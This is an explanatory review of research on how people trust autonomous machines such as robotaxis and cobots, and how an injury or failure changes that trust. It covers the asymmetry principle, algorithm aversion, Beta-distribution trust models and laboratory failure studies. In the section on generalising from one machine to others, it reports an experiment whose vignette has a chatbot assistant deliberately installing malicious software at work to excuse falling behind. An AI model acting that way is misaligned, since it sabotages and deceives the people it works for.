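# Trust between people and autonomous machines, and what an injury does to it

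## What it means to trust a machine that can hurt people

Psychologists, engineers and accident investigators all study trust in autonomous machines. These machines sense, decide and move without a person steering each action, and they include driverless cars, mobile robots, some factory arms and humanoid robots. People rely on them, and occasionally one injures someone by accident. Researchers ask how that reliance forms, how an injury changes it, and how a machine can estimate the abilities and intentions of the people around it. They cannot ethically injure volunteers to see how their trust changes, so their evidence about injury comes from real accidents and from milder substitutes for injury.

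An ordinary street crossing illustrates most of the basic ideas. Suppose that a robotaxi, a car that carries passengers with no human driver inside, has stopped at dusk, and a woman on the kerb wants to cross. If there were a driver, she would look for a face or a wave. Without one, she can judge only from the fact that the car has stopped and from what she has seen or heard of cars like it. She steps off the kerb. Once she is in front of the car, she can do very little to avoid being hit if it pulls away.

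### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The most widely used definition of trust fits her position well. Three management scholars, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, wrote in 1995 that trust is the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, and takes the risk whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, quote that definition and then define trust themselves as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and vulnerable, where the agent can be a person or an automated system.

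Lee and See called trust an attitude because they were using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The woman believes that robotaxis stop for pedestrians, feels at ease with this one, intends to cross, and crosses. Mayer and his co-authors place trust at the intention stage, while Lee and See place it at the attitude stage. Either definition works for studying injuries, as long as nobody confuses trust with reliance, which is the behaviour that follows. A person relies on the car by crossing in front of it, riding in it, or leaving it to steer.

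People can trust a machine without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on, or who find switching it on more trouble than it is worth. People may also rely on a machine despite serious misgivings, as the woman might if she crosses because she is late.

Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the car. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing the two. They write that trust varies with a person's experience and uncertainty, while trustworthiness is the extent to which a robot's body, behaviour and signals support appropriate reliance. News of a crash doesn't change how trustworthy a car is if its software stays the same. The news may greatly change people's opinion of the car, and they may be right to change their minds, since the crash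 could be the first good evidence of a fault that was there all along.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman also proposed that people judge three things in whoever they trust. Ability is competence at the task. Benevolence is good will toward the person trusting them. Integrity means keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable.

The idea of ability applies easily to a machine, because engineers can test whether a robotaxi detects a pedestrian in dark clothing. Lee and See replace integrity with what they call process, which is whether the machine's algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the person's goals. A car that always follows traffic rules has something like integrity in this sense. But integrity also includes candour after a crash, which only the company can provide.

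Benevolence is hard to apply to machines, because a car bears a pedestrian neither good will nor ill will. Lee and See replace benevolence with purpose, meaning whether people are using the machine as its designer intended, so any good will is the designer's. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, instead maps benevolence onto a robot's warmth and way of communicating. That seems a mistake where somebody could get hurt, because a company can put a pleasant voice on a dangerous machine. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues point out in *Overtrusting robots* that some people credit robots with intentions and good will they lack, and that designers can cause this through negligence as well as on purpose.

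After an injury, it helps to distinguish trust in the machine from trust in the company. If a sensor missed the woman, the collision is evidence about the car's ability, and a better sensor may fix the problem. But it won't repair trust in the company if the company then withholds the video from investigators. Lee and See draw on earlier research to argue that trust with several bases can be quite stable, while trust with a single basis tends to be fragile. A pedestrian's trust in robotaxis may well rest only on the fact that they usually stop.

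### Too much trust and too little

Whether the woman's trust is a good thing depends on what the car can do. Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a machine and what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and undertrust (Lee and See write "distrust") is trust that falls short of them. Aroyo and colleagues quote a more detailed definition by Wagner and co-workers, in which a person who overtrusts a robot underestimates the chance that it will make a mistake, how much that mistake would harm them, or both.

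Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms "misuse" and "disuse" for how people respond to automation. Misuse is relying on automation in ways that violate the assumptions it needs to work safely. Disuse is rejecting capabilities it has. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

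Both overtrust and undertrust can lead to injury. A worker who overtrusts a robot arm may reach past it while it is still, not realising that it is waiting for the next part. A driver who undertrusts a car's steering, and doesn't believe it has detected the cyclist ahead, may grab the wheel and swerve into the next lane. Undertrust also does harm that accident files don't record, when someone turns down a machine and is hurt by a less safe alternative.

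It can be hard to tell from outside whether people trust a machine too much, too little or about the right amount. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes SWORD, an armed robot that the US military sent to Iraq in 2007. Soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to be safe. Since the malfunctions were real, the soldiers' distrust may have been well calibrated, although such cases are usually labelled disuse.

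In cars, the right amount of trust depends on who is supposed to be watching the road. Driver assistance steers and brakes, but a human driver must keep watching to catch whatever the system misses. A driver who overtrusts the system and looks at a phone can no longer do that. A robotaxi passenger has no duty to watch and usually no means of steering, so nearly all of the passenger's trust goes into the decision to get in. Someone who has ridden safely in robotaxis for a year and then dozes off behind the wheel of a car with driver assistance has extended the same trust to a machine that does not warrant it. This person's trust lacks specificity, Lee and See's term for how closely trust follows a particular function and the conditions of the moment.

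Lee and See also use the term resolution for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When injuries are rare, people can hardly develop this from personal experience. Suppose one model of robotaxi hits somebody once in a million crossings and another does so once in ten million. A pedestrian who meets ten robotaxis a day will meet about 3,650 in a year, and whichever model they are, every one will almost certainly stop for her. She would have to learn about the difference from somebody else's count of accidents.

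### Who is trusting whom

The woman at the crossing is a bystander who never chose the robotaxi. Its passenger is a user, who chose it and could have taken the bus. A co-worker in a warehouse is between the two, because the employer picked the robot, perhaps after the worker had taken the job, but the worker sees it all day and learns how it moves, which a passer-by can't do. The regulator is in no physical danger but takes risks on other people's behalf, and can demand crash records or withdraw a permit.

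Mayer and his co-authors define trust in terms of willingness, which fits the bystander only in part, because she can choose when to cross her street but has no say in whether driverless cars use it. Pagliarani and colleagues include bystanders as well as direct users in their definition of trustworthiness. This seems right, since a robot that only its trained operator can predict is still a hazard to everybody else. The regulator's judgement may also influence the bystander's. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role, and people could come to trust a car because it has a permit.

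Autonomous machines also rely on estimates about people. The robotaxi's software has to estimate whether the woman is about to step out, and a driver-assistance system may have to estimate whether the driver is looking at the road. Roboticists use the term "artificial trust" for a machine's estimate of how far it can rely on a person. The word "trust" is a stretch here, because the car has nothing at stake and the woman is the one who gets hurt if its estimate is wrong.

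### How researchers measure trust

The most common way to measure trust in a robot is a questionnaire that asks people to rate how reliable or trustworthy it seems. Researchers also measure behavior, such as how much money participants stake on a robot partner in an economic game or how close they let a robot come. Another measure is how often people intervene, since people who trust a robot less step in sooner, as Hancock and colleagues note. Outside the laboratory, researchers can track continued use, such as whether passengers book another ride.

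These measures often give different results. Aroyo and colleagues describe an experiment by Salem and co-workers in which a robot behaved erratically. Participants rated it less reliable and less trustworthy on a questionnaire, but still carried out most of its requests, even ones that damaged property or gave away private information. In a staged emergency that Robinette and co-workers set up, people tended to follow a robot that had malfunctioned earlier instead of the emergency signs. Volunteers may obey because they assume somebody at the university has checked the equipment, in which case their obedience shows trust in the university.

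The other measures of trust also have limits. A person who steps back from a robot may distrust it or may only be startled, since Pagliarani and colleagues note that fast, close approaches can startle people involuntarily. Stakes in a game measure willingness to lose money, which may have little to do with willingness to risk injury. Continued use depends on price and on what else is available. After an injury, a survey could therefore accurately show a collapse in trust even while passenger numbers hold steady.

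### Which factors matter most

Hancock and colleagues carried out the first large meta-analysis of trust in robots, averaging results across many studies. They gathered 29 studies from 1996 to 2010, of which 10 had usable correlations and 11 had usable experimental comparisons. They sorted the influences on trust into those of the robot, the human and the environment, and divided the robot category into performance (reliability, false alarms, failure rate) and attributes such as appearance, personality and physical closeness.

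The table shows their results alongside those of a 2021 update. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association. The experimental measure, d, is the gap between two groups' average trust, measured in standard deviations.

| Factor | r, 2011 | d, 2011 | r, 2021 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot performance | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Robot attributes | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Human factors | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.22 to 0.27 |
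| Environment (team and task) | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.17 to 0.27 |

Performance is the strongest factor throughout, but some of the 2011 figures are based on very little evidence. The 0.71 comes from two studies. The correlation of 0.34 averages five studies whose results varied widely. Sampling error explained only about 3 per cent of that variation, and the usual rule of thumb is that it should explain at least 75 per cent before the results are treated as one consistent effect. The figure of −0.02 for human factors also comes from only two experiments, and Hancock and colleagues warned against concluding from it that people's characteristics are unimportant.

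The update, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, kept the three categories and added factors to each. According to *Between Fear and Trust* (2022), a paper on older adults and assistive robots, the update still found that the robot matters most, but that a user's personality, culture, expertise and comfort with robots matter too. The 2021 effect sizes in the table are those Kalluri reproduces to check a simulation. They need some caution because Kalluri gives the number of studies behind them as 69 in one passage and 142 in another.

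It is doubtful how far these findings apply to injury. Handing someone the wrong tool and breaking their wrist both count as poor performance by a robot, but experimenters can deliberately cause only the first. Nearly all the studies in the 2011 analysis also measured trust by asking people once, after a single interaction.

*A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, came closer to studying physical danger. It grouped 21 studies from 2011 to 2020 by what participants stood to lose; 12 of the studies measured behaviour at least in part. The changes that experimenters made to a robot or its setting raised trust by 0.33 on average, on a scale similar to Cohen's d. The average was 0.49 when people had to depend on a robot of uncertain competence and 0.13 when they were near a large, heavy robot. The second average came from three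 results and was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the differences between categories could be due to chance. It also excluded two other large-robot results, both showing a fall in trust, which McKenna and colleagues treated as outliers.

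## Theory: why one failure can outweigh many successes

### The asymmetry principle

People usually come to trust a machine over many uneventful encounters, and an injury is a single event. The best-known explanation of why that event might outweigh the others comes from research on nuclear power. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) wrote that trust is "typically created rather slowly, but it can be destroyed in an instant". Psychologists call this the asymmetry principle.

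Slovic's evidence was a survey about a fictitious nuclear power plant. People read 45 news items about the plant's management and marked whether each one would raise or lower their trust, and by how much. Some items were good news, such as good record keeping, and others were bad news, such as poor record keeping. People rated each item as though it were the only one, according to the archived record of the survey (Slovic, 1998, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*). Slovic's paper reported only the most extreme answers, so Eiser and White (2006) analyzed the full data in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*. Bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points and good news raised it by 3.07, on a scale that ran to 7 in each direction.

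The difference is clear but not enormous. If the effects simply added up, two pieces of good news would more than make up for one piece of bad news, so one piece of bad news would hardly destroy trust in an instant.

Slovic's explanation was partly that bad events are easier to notice. An accident or a lie is a specific event that people can report, while a day of safe operation at a plant gives them nothing specific to report. The same is true of a day of safe robotaxi rides. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, likewise attribute the greater weight of negative events to their visible consequences. Distrust can also sustain itself. Eiser and White cite research in which distrustful people avoided others and so had fewer chances to learn good things about them. Someone who gives up robotaxis after a crash won't have the uneventful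 rides that might have changed their mind.

Later studies found that much of the asymmetry depends on what people thought beforehand. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good news, but British opinion was already against such food, and people with clear views in either direction interpreted events to fit them. Yet people with intermediate views, who had no strong opinion to confirm, also gave more weight to bad news. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys about the nuclear industry and the food supply in which people's initial trust mattered as well as the type of news. In an experiment that Eiser and White describe, participants read about the same kinds of events in either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical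 industry. Bad news had more effect for nuclear power, but good news had more effect for pharmaceuticals, which people already viewed less negatively.

If this carries over to robots, an injury should reduce trust most among people who already dislike the machines or have not made up their minds. Many people may be undecided while the machines are new.

Even a real catastrophe may change attitudes less than the principle suggests. Eiser and two co-workers surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl disaster and contacted the same people again afterwards. Opinion had moved only modestly against nuclear power, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well. However, the survey measured attitudes to an industry, and the reactor was in another country.

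What an operator does about a failure can affect trust as much as the failure itself. In Slovic's survey, falsified records and a covered-up problem were among the most severe items of bad news, while a serious accident that the plant brought under control was among the mildest. White and Eiser later compared stories in which plant managers detected a danger, missed one, raised a false alarm or correctly gave the all-clear, and were either open about it or not. On a scale from −3 to 3, trust rose by an average of 0.22 points when the managers were open and fell by 0.80 when they were not. Whether their judgement had been correct made no significant difference overall, mainly because a false alarm raised trust if they were open about it. The only very large fall came when managers missed a danger and were not open about it.

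A robotaxi raises a false alarm when it brakes hard for a plastic bag, and misses a danger when it hits a pedestrian it failed to detect. If the nuclear results apply, people should forgive the false alarm far more easily, at least the first time. Eiser and White expect repeated false alarms to gradually reduce trust.

Wacquez and colleagues borrow the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between disappointment and betrayal, which helps to explain the effect of secrecy. Betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm, so a robot that malfunctions can only disappoint people, while a company that hides the video of a crash can betray them.

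Slovic's items also mixed single events with standing policies, such as careful selection and training of staff. When Eiser and White separated them, good policies raised trust by 3.64 points and single good events by 2.50. Single bad events lowered it by 5.10, more than bad policies did. A second study again found that good policies affected trust more than good events, but it found little difference between bad policies and bad events. One safe robotaxi ride is a single good event, so these figures suggest it would raise trust less than a good safety policy would.

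### Algorithm aversion and the expectation of perfection

The asymmetry principle applies to both people and machines. Another explanation, specific to machines, is that people expect them to be perfect and so take a single error as proof that something is wrong, whereas they expect other people to make occasional mistakes. Psychologists call the expectation that machines will be perfect the perfect automation schema.

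Some of the best-known evidence on how people react to machine errors comes from research on forecasting algorithms, not robots. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) report five studies, with about 2,400 people, on why people often prefer a human forecaster to a more accurate algorithm. They named this preference algorithm aversion.

In the first study, 361 participants played admissions officers and used real application data to predict how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. One group first saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, a second made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of $1 for each of ten forecasts within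 5 percentiles of the truth.

The model would have earned people $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own forecasts, but those who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it. People who had seen only the model's forecasts rated their confidence in it at 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. In most of the studies, even those who saw it do better chose it significantly less often than people who had not seen it perform.

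The result also held when participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, and when the task was to rank American states by number of airline passengers. In the airline task, the human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

In the larger airline study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected to get about 17 right themselves, and people actually got about 2. Disappointment with the model's accuracy could explain some of the loss of confidence in it.

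Unmet expectations can't fully explain why people turn away from a model after seeing it make mistakes. Among people who thought the model would make more perfect forecasts than they would, 63 per cent of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55 per cent of those who had. In the smaller airline study, people who had seen the model's errors said it had done about as well as they expected. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people decide a model is bad after small mistakes more quickly than they decide a person is bad after larger ones.

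Participants in these experiments saw 10 or 15 forecasts, and the model's predictions about students missed by an average of 23 percentiles, so the results don't show that people abandon a machine after one error, though writers often cite them as evidence of this. Losing some confidence in such a model seems reasonable, but participants made a mistake when they chose a human forecaster who missed by even more. They also risked only a lost bonus, so the experiments can't show how people would react to an injury.

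In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people in head-to-head comparisons made more use of advice from an algorithm than from a person, which challenged the idea that people generally dislike algorithms. This is compatible with the 2015 experiments, where participants who had not seen the model perform also had more confidence in it than in human forecasts. People seem to favour the machine at first and change their minds when they see it make mistakes.

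Control matters too. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up to the 2015 work, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. In one study, how much they could adjust them made no difference to their willingness. Tiny adjustments can't remove most errors, so the errors alone can't have put people off. A robotaxi passenger usually can't adjust the driving, and a pedestrian has even less control.

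### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, put the asymmetry into a simple equation. They represent a person's trust at any moment by a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, determine its shape, and the predicted level of trust is its mean:

trust = a / (a + b)

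One can think of a as the person's accumulated good experience and b as the bad. Each time the robot succeeds, a grows by a fixed amount, w_s, and each time it fails, b grows by another fixed amount, w_f. The starting values of a and b represent the person's attitude before the first encounter, so four numbers describe each person.

In an illustration with invented numbers, someone has a = 20 and b = 2, and each success has a weight of 1, each ordinary failure 3, and each injury 20.

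| Situation | a | b | Trust | Successes needed to return to 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any failure | 20 | 2 | 0.91 | none |
| After an ordinary failure | 20 | 5 | 0.80 | 30 |
| After an injury instead | 20 | 22 | 0.48 | 200 |

The weight of 20 is an assumption. Laboratory studies have measured how much trust people lose when a robot makes a harmless error, but nobody has measured the weight of an injury. Guo and Yang's model doesn't distinguish a small failure from a severe one, since it counts each task only as a success or a failure.

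Trust returns to its old level only when a is again ten times b, so the number of successes needed is ten times the weight of the failure. The more someone trusts a machine, the longer the recovery takes. At a trust level of 0.99, where a is 99 times b, the same injury would take 1,980 successes to undo. A longer record with the same ratio reduces the drop in trust but not the number of successes needed to recover. If a person starts with a = 200 and b = 20, their trust drops only to 0.83, but it still takes 200 successes to get back to 0.91.

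Failures can outweigh successes in this model even when both have the same weight. With a = 20, b = 2 and both weights equal to 1, a success raises trust from 0.909 to 0.913, while a failure lowers it to 0.870, a change about ten times as large. Someone who already trusts a machine has little room to trust it more and plenty of room to trust it less. Guo and Yang worked out the general condition. A failure moves trust further than a success whenever

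a / b > w_s (D + w_f) / [w_f (D + w_s)], where D = a + b.

If the weights are equal, the right-hand side is 1, so failures have the larger effect on anyone whose trust is above one half. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) found a similar pattern with a different model, in an experiment where a robot cleared objects from a table. The more people trusted the robot, the more trust they lost when it failed.

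People also seem to give failures extra weight. Guo and Yang fitted their model to data from 39 participants in a simulated surveillance mission with four drones. The drones detected threats correctly 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most participants, the weight on failures, w_f, was larger than the weight on successes, w_s. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024), which applies a related model to smaller steps within a task, also reports results consistent with failures weighing at least as much as successes.

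The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang sorted participants into "Bayesian decision makers", who roughly followed it, "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed very low. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) found the same three types among 130 people who used a less reliable detector. The disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less of the technology, so their distrust probably didn't come from a single failure.

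Extra weight on failures also has a lasting cost. If a machine succeeds with a constant probability r, trust in the model eventually settles at

r w_s / [r w_s + (1 − r) w_f].

For a machine that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, equal weights give a final trust level of 0.90. If failures weigh three times as much as successes, the final level is only 0.75, and it stays there however much more experience people gain. The difference is tiny when failures are very rare. If a robotaxi injures someone in one crossing out of a million, and an injury weighs 20 times as much as a safe crossing, trust still settles at about 0.99998. But this calculation assumes that people register every safe crossing, which Slovic argued they don't do.

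The model also assumes that the machine's ability never changes. When a company fixes the fault that caused an injury, a sensible person might regain much of their trust at once, but in the model trust recovers only through new successes.

### How far one injury should move a reasonable observer

The Beta model describes how people's trust changes, but not how much it should change. Suppose an observer thinks a new robotaxi fleet is either sound, injuring one person per 10 million miles on average, or flawed, injuring one per million, and gives the flawed case a probability of 10 per cent. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the records of deployed fleets.

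The fleet then causes one injury in its first million miles. If injuries occur independently at a steady rate, a flawed fleet has about a 37 per cent chance of causing exactly one injury over that distance, and a sound fleet about a 9 per cent chance. Because this result is about four times as likely if the fleet is flawed, her odds that it is flawed rise from 1:9 to about 4:9, or from a probability of 10 per cent to 31 per cent. Her estimate of the injury rate doubles, from 0.19 to 0.38 per million miles.

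If the fleet had driven that first million miles without injuring anyone, the probability of a flaw would have fallen only from 10 to about 4 per cent. A reasonable observer therefore also reacts more strongly to an injury than to its absence, even without a special dislike of bad news, because injuries are rare and a flawed fleet causes them ten times as often as one without the flaw.

Now suppose that the single injury comes over 10 million miles. A flawed fleet would be expected to injure about ten people over that distance, and its chance of injuring exactly one is about 1 in 2,200. For a sound fleet the chance is 37 per cent. The probability that the fleet is flawed therefore falls from 10 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. One injury should have worried her in the first case, but only one in 10 million miles is excellent evidence that the fleet is sound. If a news report of a crash omits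 the mileage, she lacks the figure she most needs to judge the fleet.

After an injury in the first million miles, it would take about 1.6 million more miles without one to bring the probability back to 10 per cent. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover that in about five months. A person travelling 10,000 miles a year would need more than 150 years, and so has to rely on the fleet's record.

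An observer's starting beliefs strongly affect how likely a flaw should seem once someone has been hurt. After the same early injury, an observer who began with a 1 per cent probability of a flaw should end up at about 4 per cent, and one who began at 50 per cent should end up at about 80. This is a reason to be careful with the surveys in which people interpreted news to fit their existing attitudes. Some of that may have been bias, but people who start with different beliefs should often finish with different ones.

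The details of an accident can matter more than the count. She learns very little about the robotaxi's software from an injury if another driver ran a red light and hit the robotaxi. But if the robotaxi drove into a pedestrian standing in plain view, that one case might justify a rise to well above 31 per cent.

### Why one car's fault is evidence about the others

When a human driver misjudges a gap and knocks someone down, the accident is evidence mainly about his own driving. Robotaxis in the same fleet usually run the same software, so if a software fault makes one of them misjudge a gap, the others would probably misjudge it too. The fault also has more chances to do harm, because a situation that each car meets once a year will come up nearly three times a day in a fleet of a thousand.

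This partly justifies a reaction that would look excessive after a human driver's mistake. It may be sensible to stop every copy of a car with an unexplained fault until engineers understand the fault, even though nobody would take every taxi in a city off the road because one driver had been careless.

The argument has limits. A worn brake or a dirty camera may affect only one car, and a fault in one company's software may not exist in another's. Also, if one car's collision counts against every car that shares its software, it is only fair to count the safe miles of all those cars too.

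People generalise from one machine to others, sometimes more than shared software can justify. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) describes 13 earlier experiments by Longoni and co-workers, with more than 3,000 people, about mistakes in government welfare programmes. An AI system's failure lowered people's opinion of other AI systems more than a human's failure lowered their opinion of other humans.

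Manoli and her co-authors tested whether one assistant's immoral behaviour damages opinions of others like it. Participants read about an assistant, either a person or a chatbot, that deliberately installed malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. In the first study, with about 720 people, this damaged opinions of the group the assistant belonged to, either chatbot assistants or human assistants, with no significant difference between the two. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and participants judged "AIs, in general" or "humans, in general". The AI's behaviour still damaged opinions of AIs in general, but the person's behaviour did not affect opinions of humans in general.

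AI systems in general don't share software, so participants who thought worse of all of them could not have been reasoning only from shared software. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as an outgroup whose members are much alike. But the experiments measured moral judgements of a deliberate act, so they are only indirect evidence about trust after an accident.

Some of this wider distrust may have a better reason. In one experiment that Eiser and White report, a doctor's mistaken judgement that a situation was safe lowered trust in doctors generally, though less than in that doctor. They suggest that such a mistake undermines trust in the system that gave the person the role. If a regulator gives permits to two robotaxi companies and one company's car injures someone through an obvious fault, people have some reason to wonder how carefully the regulator checked the other company.

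### Whether the reaction is mere bias

A sceptic could say that these explanations are rationalisations and that people simply overreact to bad news, especially about machines. The forecasting experiments are good evidence for that view. Participants saw the model's errors and the human's side by side, and many unreasonably bet on the human even though the model's errors were smaller.

But bias can't be the whole explanation, since bad news does not always have the larger effect. In experiments described in the psychology magazine In-Mind, people saw neutral shapes paired with pleasant or unpleasant pictures. When only one shape out of five came with an unpleasant picture, that picture had an unusually strong influence, and so did a pleasant picture when it was the rare one. Rarity seems to account for much of the effect, and rare events often carry more information. Injuries are rare in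 any fleet that regulators would allow on the road, so people should notice them more than safe rides even if they have no general bias towards bad news.

Engineers also build this asymmetry into machines. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) describes a system that estimates how far to trust the agents supplying it with sensor data, using a Beta distribution like Guo and Yang's. Because an attacker could exploit equal weights for good and bad evidence, the system gives extra weight to evidence against an agent. Trust therefore takes a lot of consistent data to build and only a little inconsistent data to lose. The same reasoning applies to a pedestrian, because wrongly trusting a robotaxi could kill her, while wrongly distrusting it would delay her by only a few seconds.

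That system also guards against overreaction. If all negative evidence had a weight of 9, a report that was 90 per cent consistent would count equally for and against the agent. The system therefore applies the extra weight only when a report's consistency falls below a threshold. A person who treats every hesitant stop by a robotaxi as a sign of danger has no such threshold.

A sharp loss of trust after an early, unexplained injury is close to what the arithmetic supports. The loss looks more like bias if it stays just as large after millions of safe miles, or extends to machines that have nothing in common with the one that failed. An experimenter could test this by telling one group that a fleet has had one injury in its first million miles, and another group that it has had one in 10 million. If both groups lost the same amount of trust, they would be reacting to the injury and ignoring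 the safety record.

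## Laboratory experiments: how people react when a robot fails

In laboratory experiments, researchers make a robot fumble a bottle or break a promise and measure how much people's trust in it falls. In most experiments, it falls sharply. The results differ on whether this loss changes how people behave and whether an apology can restore trust.

### A fumbled bottle

The online experiment in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured people's confidence in a robot by having them bet on it. The 326 participants watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable water bottle in a bin. Before each video, they bet $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers counted this rating as positive for a bet on the robot and negative for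 a bet on the coin, which gave a perceived reliability score from −5 to 5.

The first video had 11 versions, and about 30 participants watched each one. In some, the arm fumbled the grasp and pushed the bottle along, or froze for 15 seconds and gave up. In others, it moved smoothly but did the wrong thing, such as throwing away a stapler. Other versions showed one of these failures followed immediately by a success, or only a success. The table shows how much the score changed after the first video.

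| What the robot did | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Fumbled the grasp | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Succeeded without failing | – | +1.31 |

A fumble lowered trust in the robot by more than twice as much as a plain success raised it, as the asymmetry principle would predict. But the average loss over all five failures was 1.64 points, not much more than the 1.31 points gained from a success.

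The ranking of the failures is tentative, because the evidence that they differed fell just short of the threshold Violette and colleagues had set in advance (q = 0.068 after correction for running several tests, with less than 0.05 required). The thermos result is also weak evidence about forgiveness, because 42 per cent of the people who saw that video thought the robot had succeeded.

Participants' written comments support the ranking. Nearly half of those who saw the fumble or the freeze gave it as a reason to bet against the robot, compared with 3 of the 30 who saw the stapler go in the bin. One person in the stapler group believed in the robot's abilities but wasn't sure it would pick up the right item. People seem to have judged the arm partly by how skilful its movements looked. That would be a poor guide to danger, because an arm that moves smoothly could still grip the wrong thing,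 such as somebody's hand.

Everyone then watched two successes. After that, 95 per cent of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3, and the average score in every group was higher than before the first video. The robot hadn't apologised or explained anything. Those who had seen only a failure in the first video ended with an average score of 3.88, compared with 4.58 for everyone else. The gap could reflect lasting damage, but everyone else had also seen one more success by then, which may account for some of it.

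Betting on a robot rather than a coin flip also takes little trust. A person would bet $2 on a robot arm that works nine times out of ten, but would not step in front of a car that stops nine times out of ten.

### Severity and timing

In *Trust and Human Autonomy after Cobot Failures*, Glawe, Kremer and colleagues (2025) studied a failure that looked dangerous. They put 39 people in a virtual-reality warehouse with a cobot, an industrial robot designed to work close to people. Participants pulled a lever to make it fetch a package from a shelf. In the mild failure, its gripper didn't work. In the severe failure, it ran into another shelf and knocked it over, though the shelf didn't hit anyone. After either failure, participants had to climb a staircase and get the package themselves.

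Participants did six tasks with the cobot, which worked in two and failed in four. On a scale from 1 to 6, their trust averaged 4.04 after the successes and 2.71 after the failures, a very large difference (d = 1.53). When the cobot failed without explanation, trust was 2.79 after the mild failure, 1.25 points lower than after the successes. It was only another 0.44 points lower, at 2.35, after the severe failure, in which the cobot knocked over a shelf.

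An injury could still reduce trust much more than a broken gripper does. The participants had watched a shelf fall in a simulation, and their scale left little room to rate anything worse. People also have good reason to distrust a cobot that fails in four tasks out of six, even if every failure is mild.

After half of the failures, a screen beside the cobot showed what had happened and what to do next. Trust averaged 2.85 with the message and 2.57 without it, so the message recovered about a fifth of the loss. Glawe and colleagues calculated a partial eta squared (the share of the variation in trust that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside) of 0.199 for severity and 0.143 for the message. The message seemed to help more after the severe failure, but with so few participants that difference could be due to chance.

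In *A matter of consequences* (2023), Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues varied the timing and severity of a robot's errors. They gave 154 people an interactive storyboard about a robot called Jace, whose errors had minor or severe consequences, and asked them to make decisions in an imagined emergency. In a second study, six people met a real robot repeatedly over three weeks. Rossi and colleagues concluded that errors damaged trust more when they were severe and when they came at the beginning. Six people are too few to establish much, but the second study is one of the few to have followed trust in a robot for more than a few hours.

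Other research suggests that late errors matter more. Violette and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Luebbers and co-workers on recency bias, the tendency to judge a robot mainly by what it did last. Violette's group also warns that repeated failures would probably undo the confidence their own participants regained.

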